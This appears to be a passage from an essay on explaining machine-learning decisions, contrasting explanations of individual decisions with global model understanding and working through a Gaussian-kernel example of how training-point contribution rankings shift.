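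Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue for explaining individual decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A person refused a loan needs to understand the decision, contest it if it is wrong, and know what would change it. A description of the whole model may not help with any of these. For a kernel machine, the contributions show which past cases counted for and against the applicant, although a bank probably couldn't show one customer another's file.

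Explanations of individual decisions can't show whether the model treats comparable people alike. An Indian person in the FairFace test would learn from one explanation that the top landmark was Middle Eastern, but not that this happens to 23 per cent of Indian faces. Regulators may also ask about rules instead of cases. Groenen and Greenacre give the example of a bank that can't use a neural network directly for credit scoring because its regulator expects an explanation of the scoring rules.

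In *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues compute feature-based explanations for many single predictions and study them together to understand the whole model. Their strongest point is that a plot of all the individual values can reveal a rare but large effect, whereas a single importance figure does not distinguish it from a common but small one.

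Averages can also hide the influence of individual training points. If one point adds 0.5 to the output for 2 per cent of test cases and nothing elsewhere, its average contribution is 0.01. A point that adds 0.02 to every output ranks higher, although the first could decide every prediction in the small group. Reporting averages for each group solves this only if someone knows which groups to examine. The splits in xRFM partly solve that problem because they come from the model's own behaviour, but they find groups that differ in how features affect the output, which may not be the groups a regulator cares about.

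The other common criticism is that a local explanation may not hold for the next case. Here the product form gives a definite answer, at least for a Gaussian kernel. When a test point on a line moves by δ, the ratio between the contributions of training points at a and b changes by a factor of

exp(δ(a − b)/σ²)

In the three-point ridge example, the training points at 1 and 3 contribute 0.333 and −0.436 at x = 2, so the point at 3 has the larger effect. If the test point moves left, their contributions are equal in size at about x = 1.87, and by x = 1.5 they are 0.485 and −0.234. The ranking at x = 2 therefore reverses after a move of only about 0.13. A user can calculate where the ranking changes for any pair of points from the weights, the kernel and the training points, but not from the scores at x = 2 alone.
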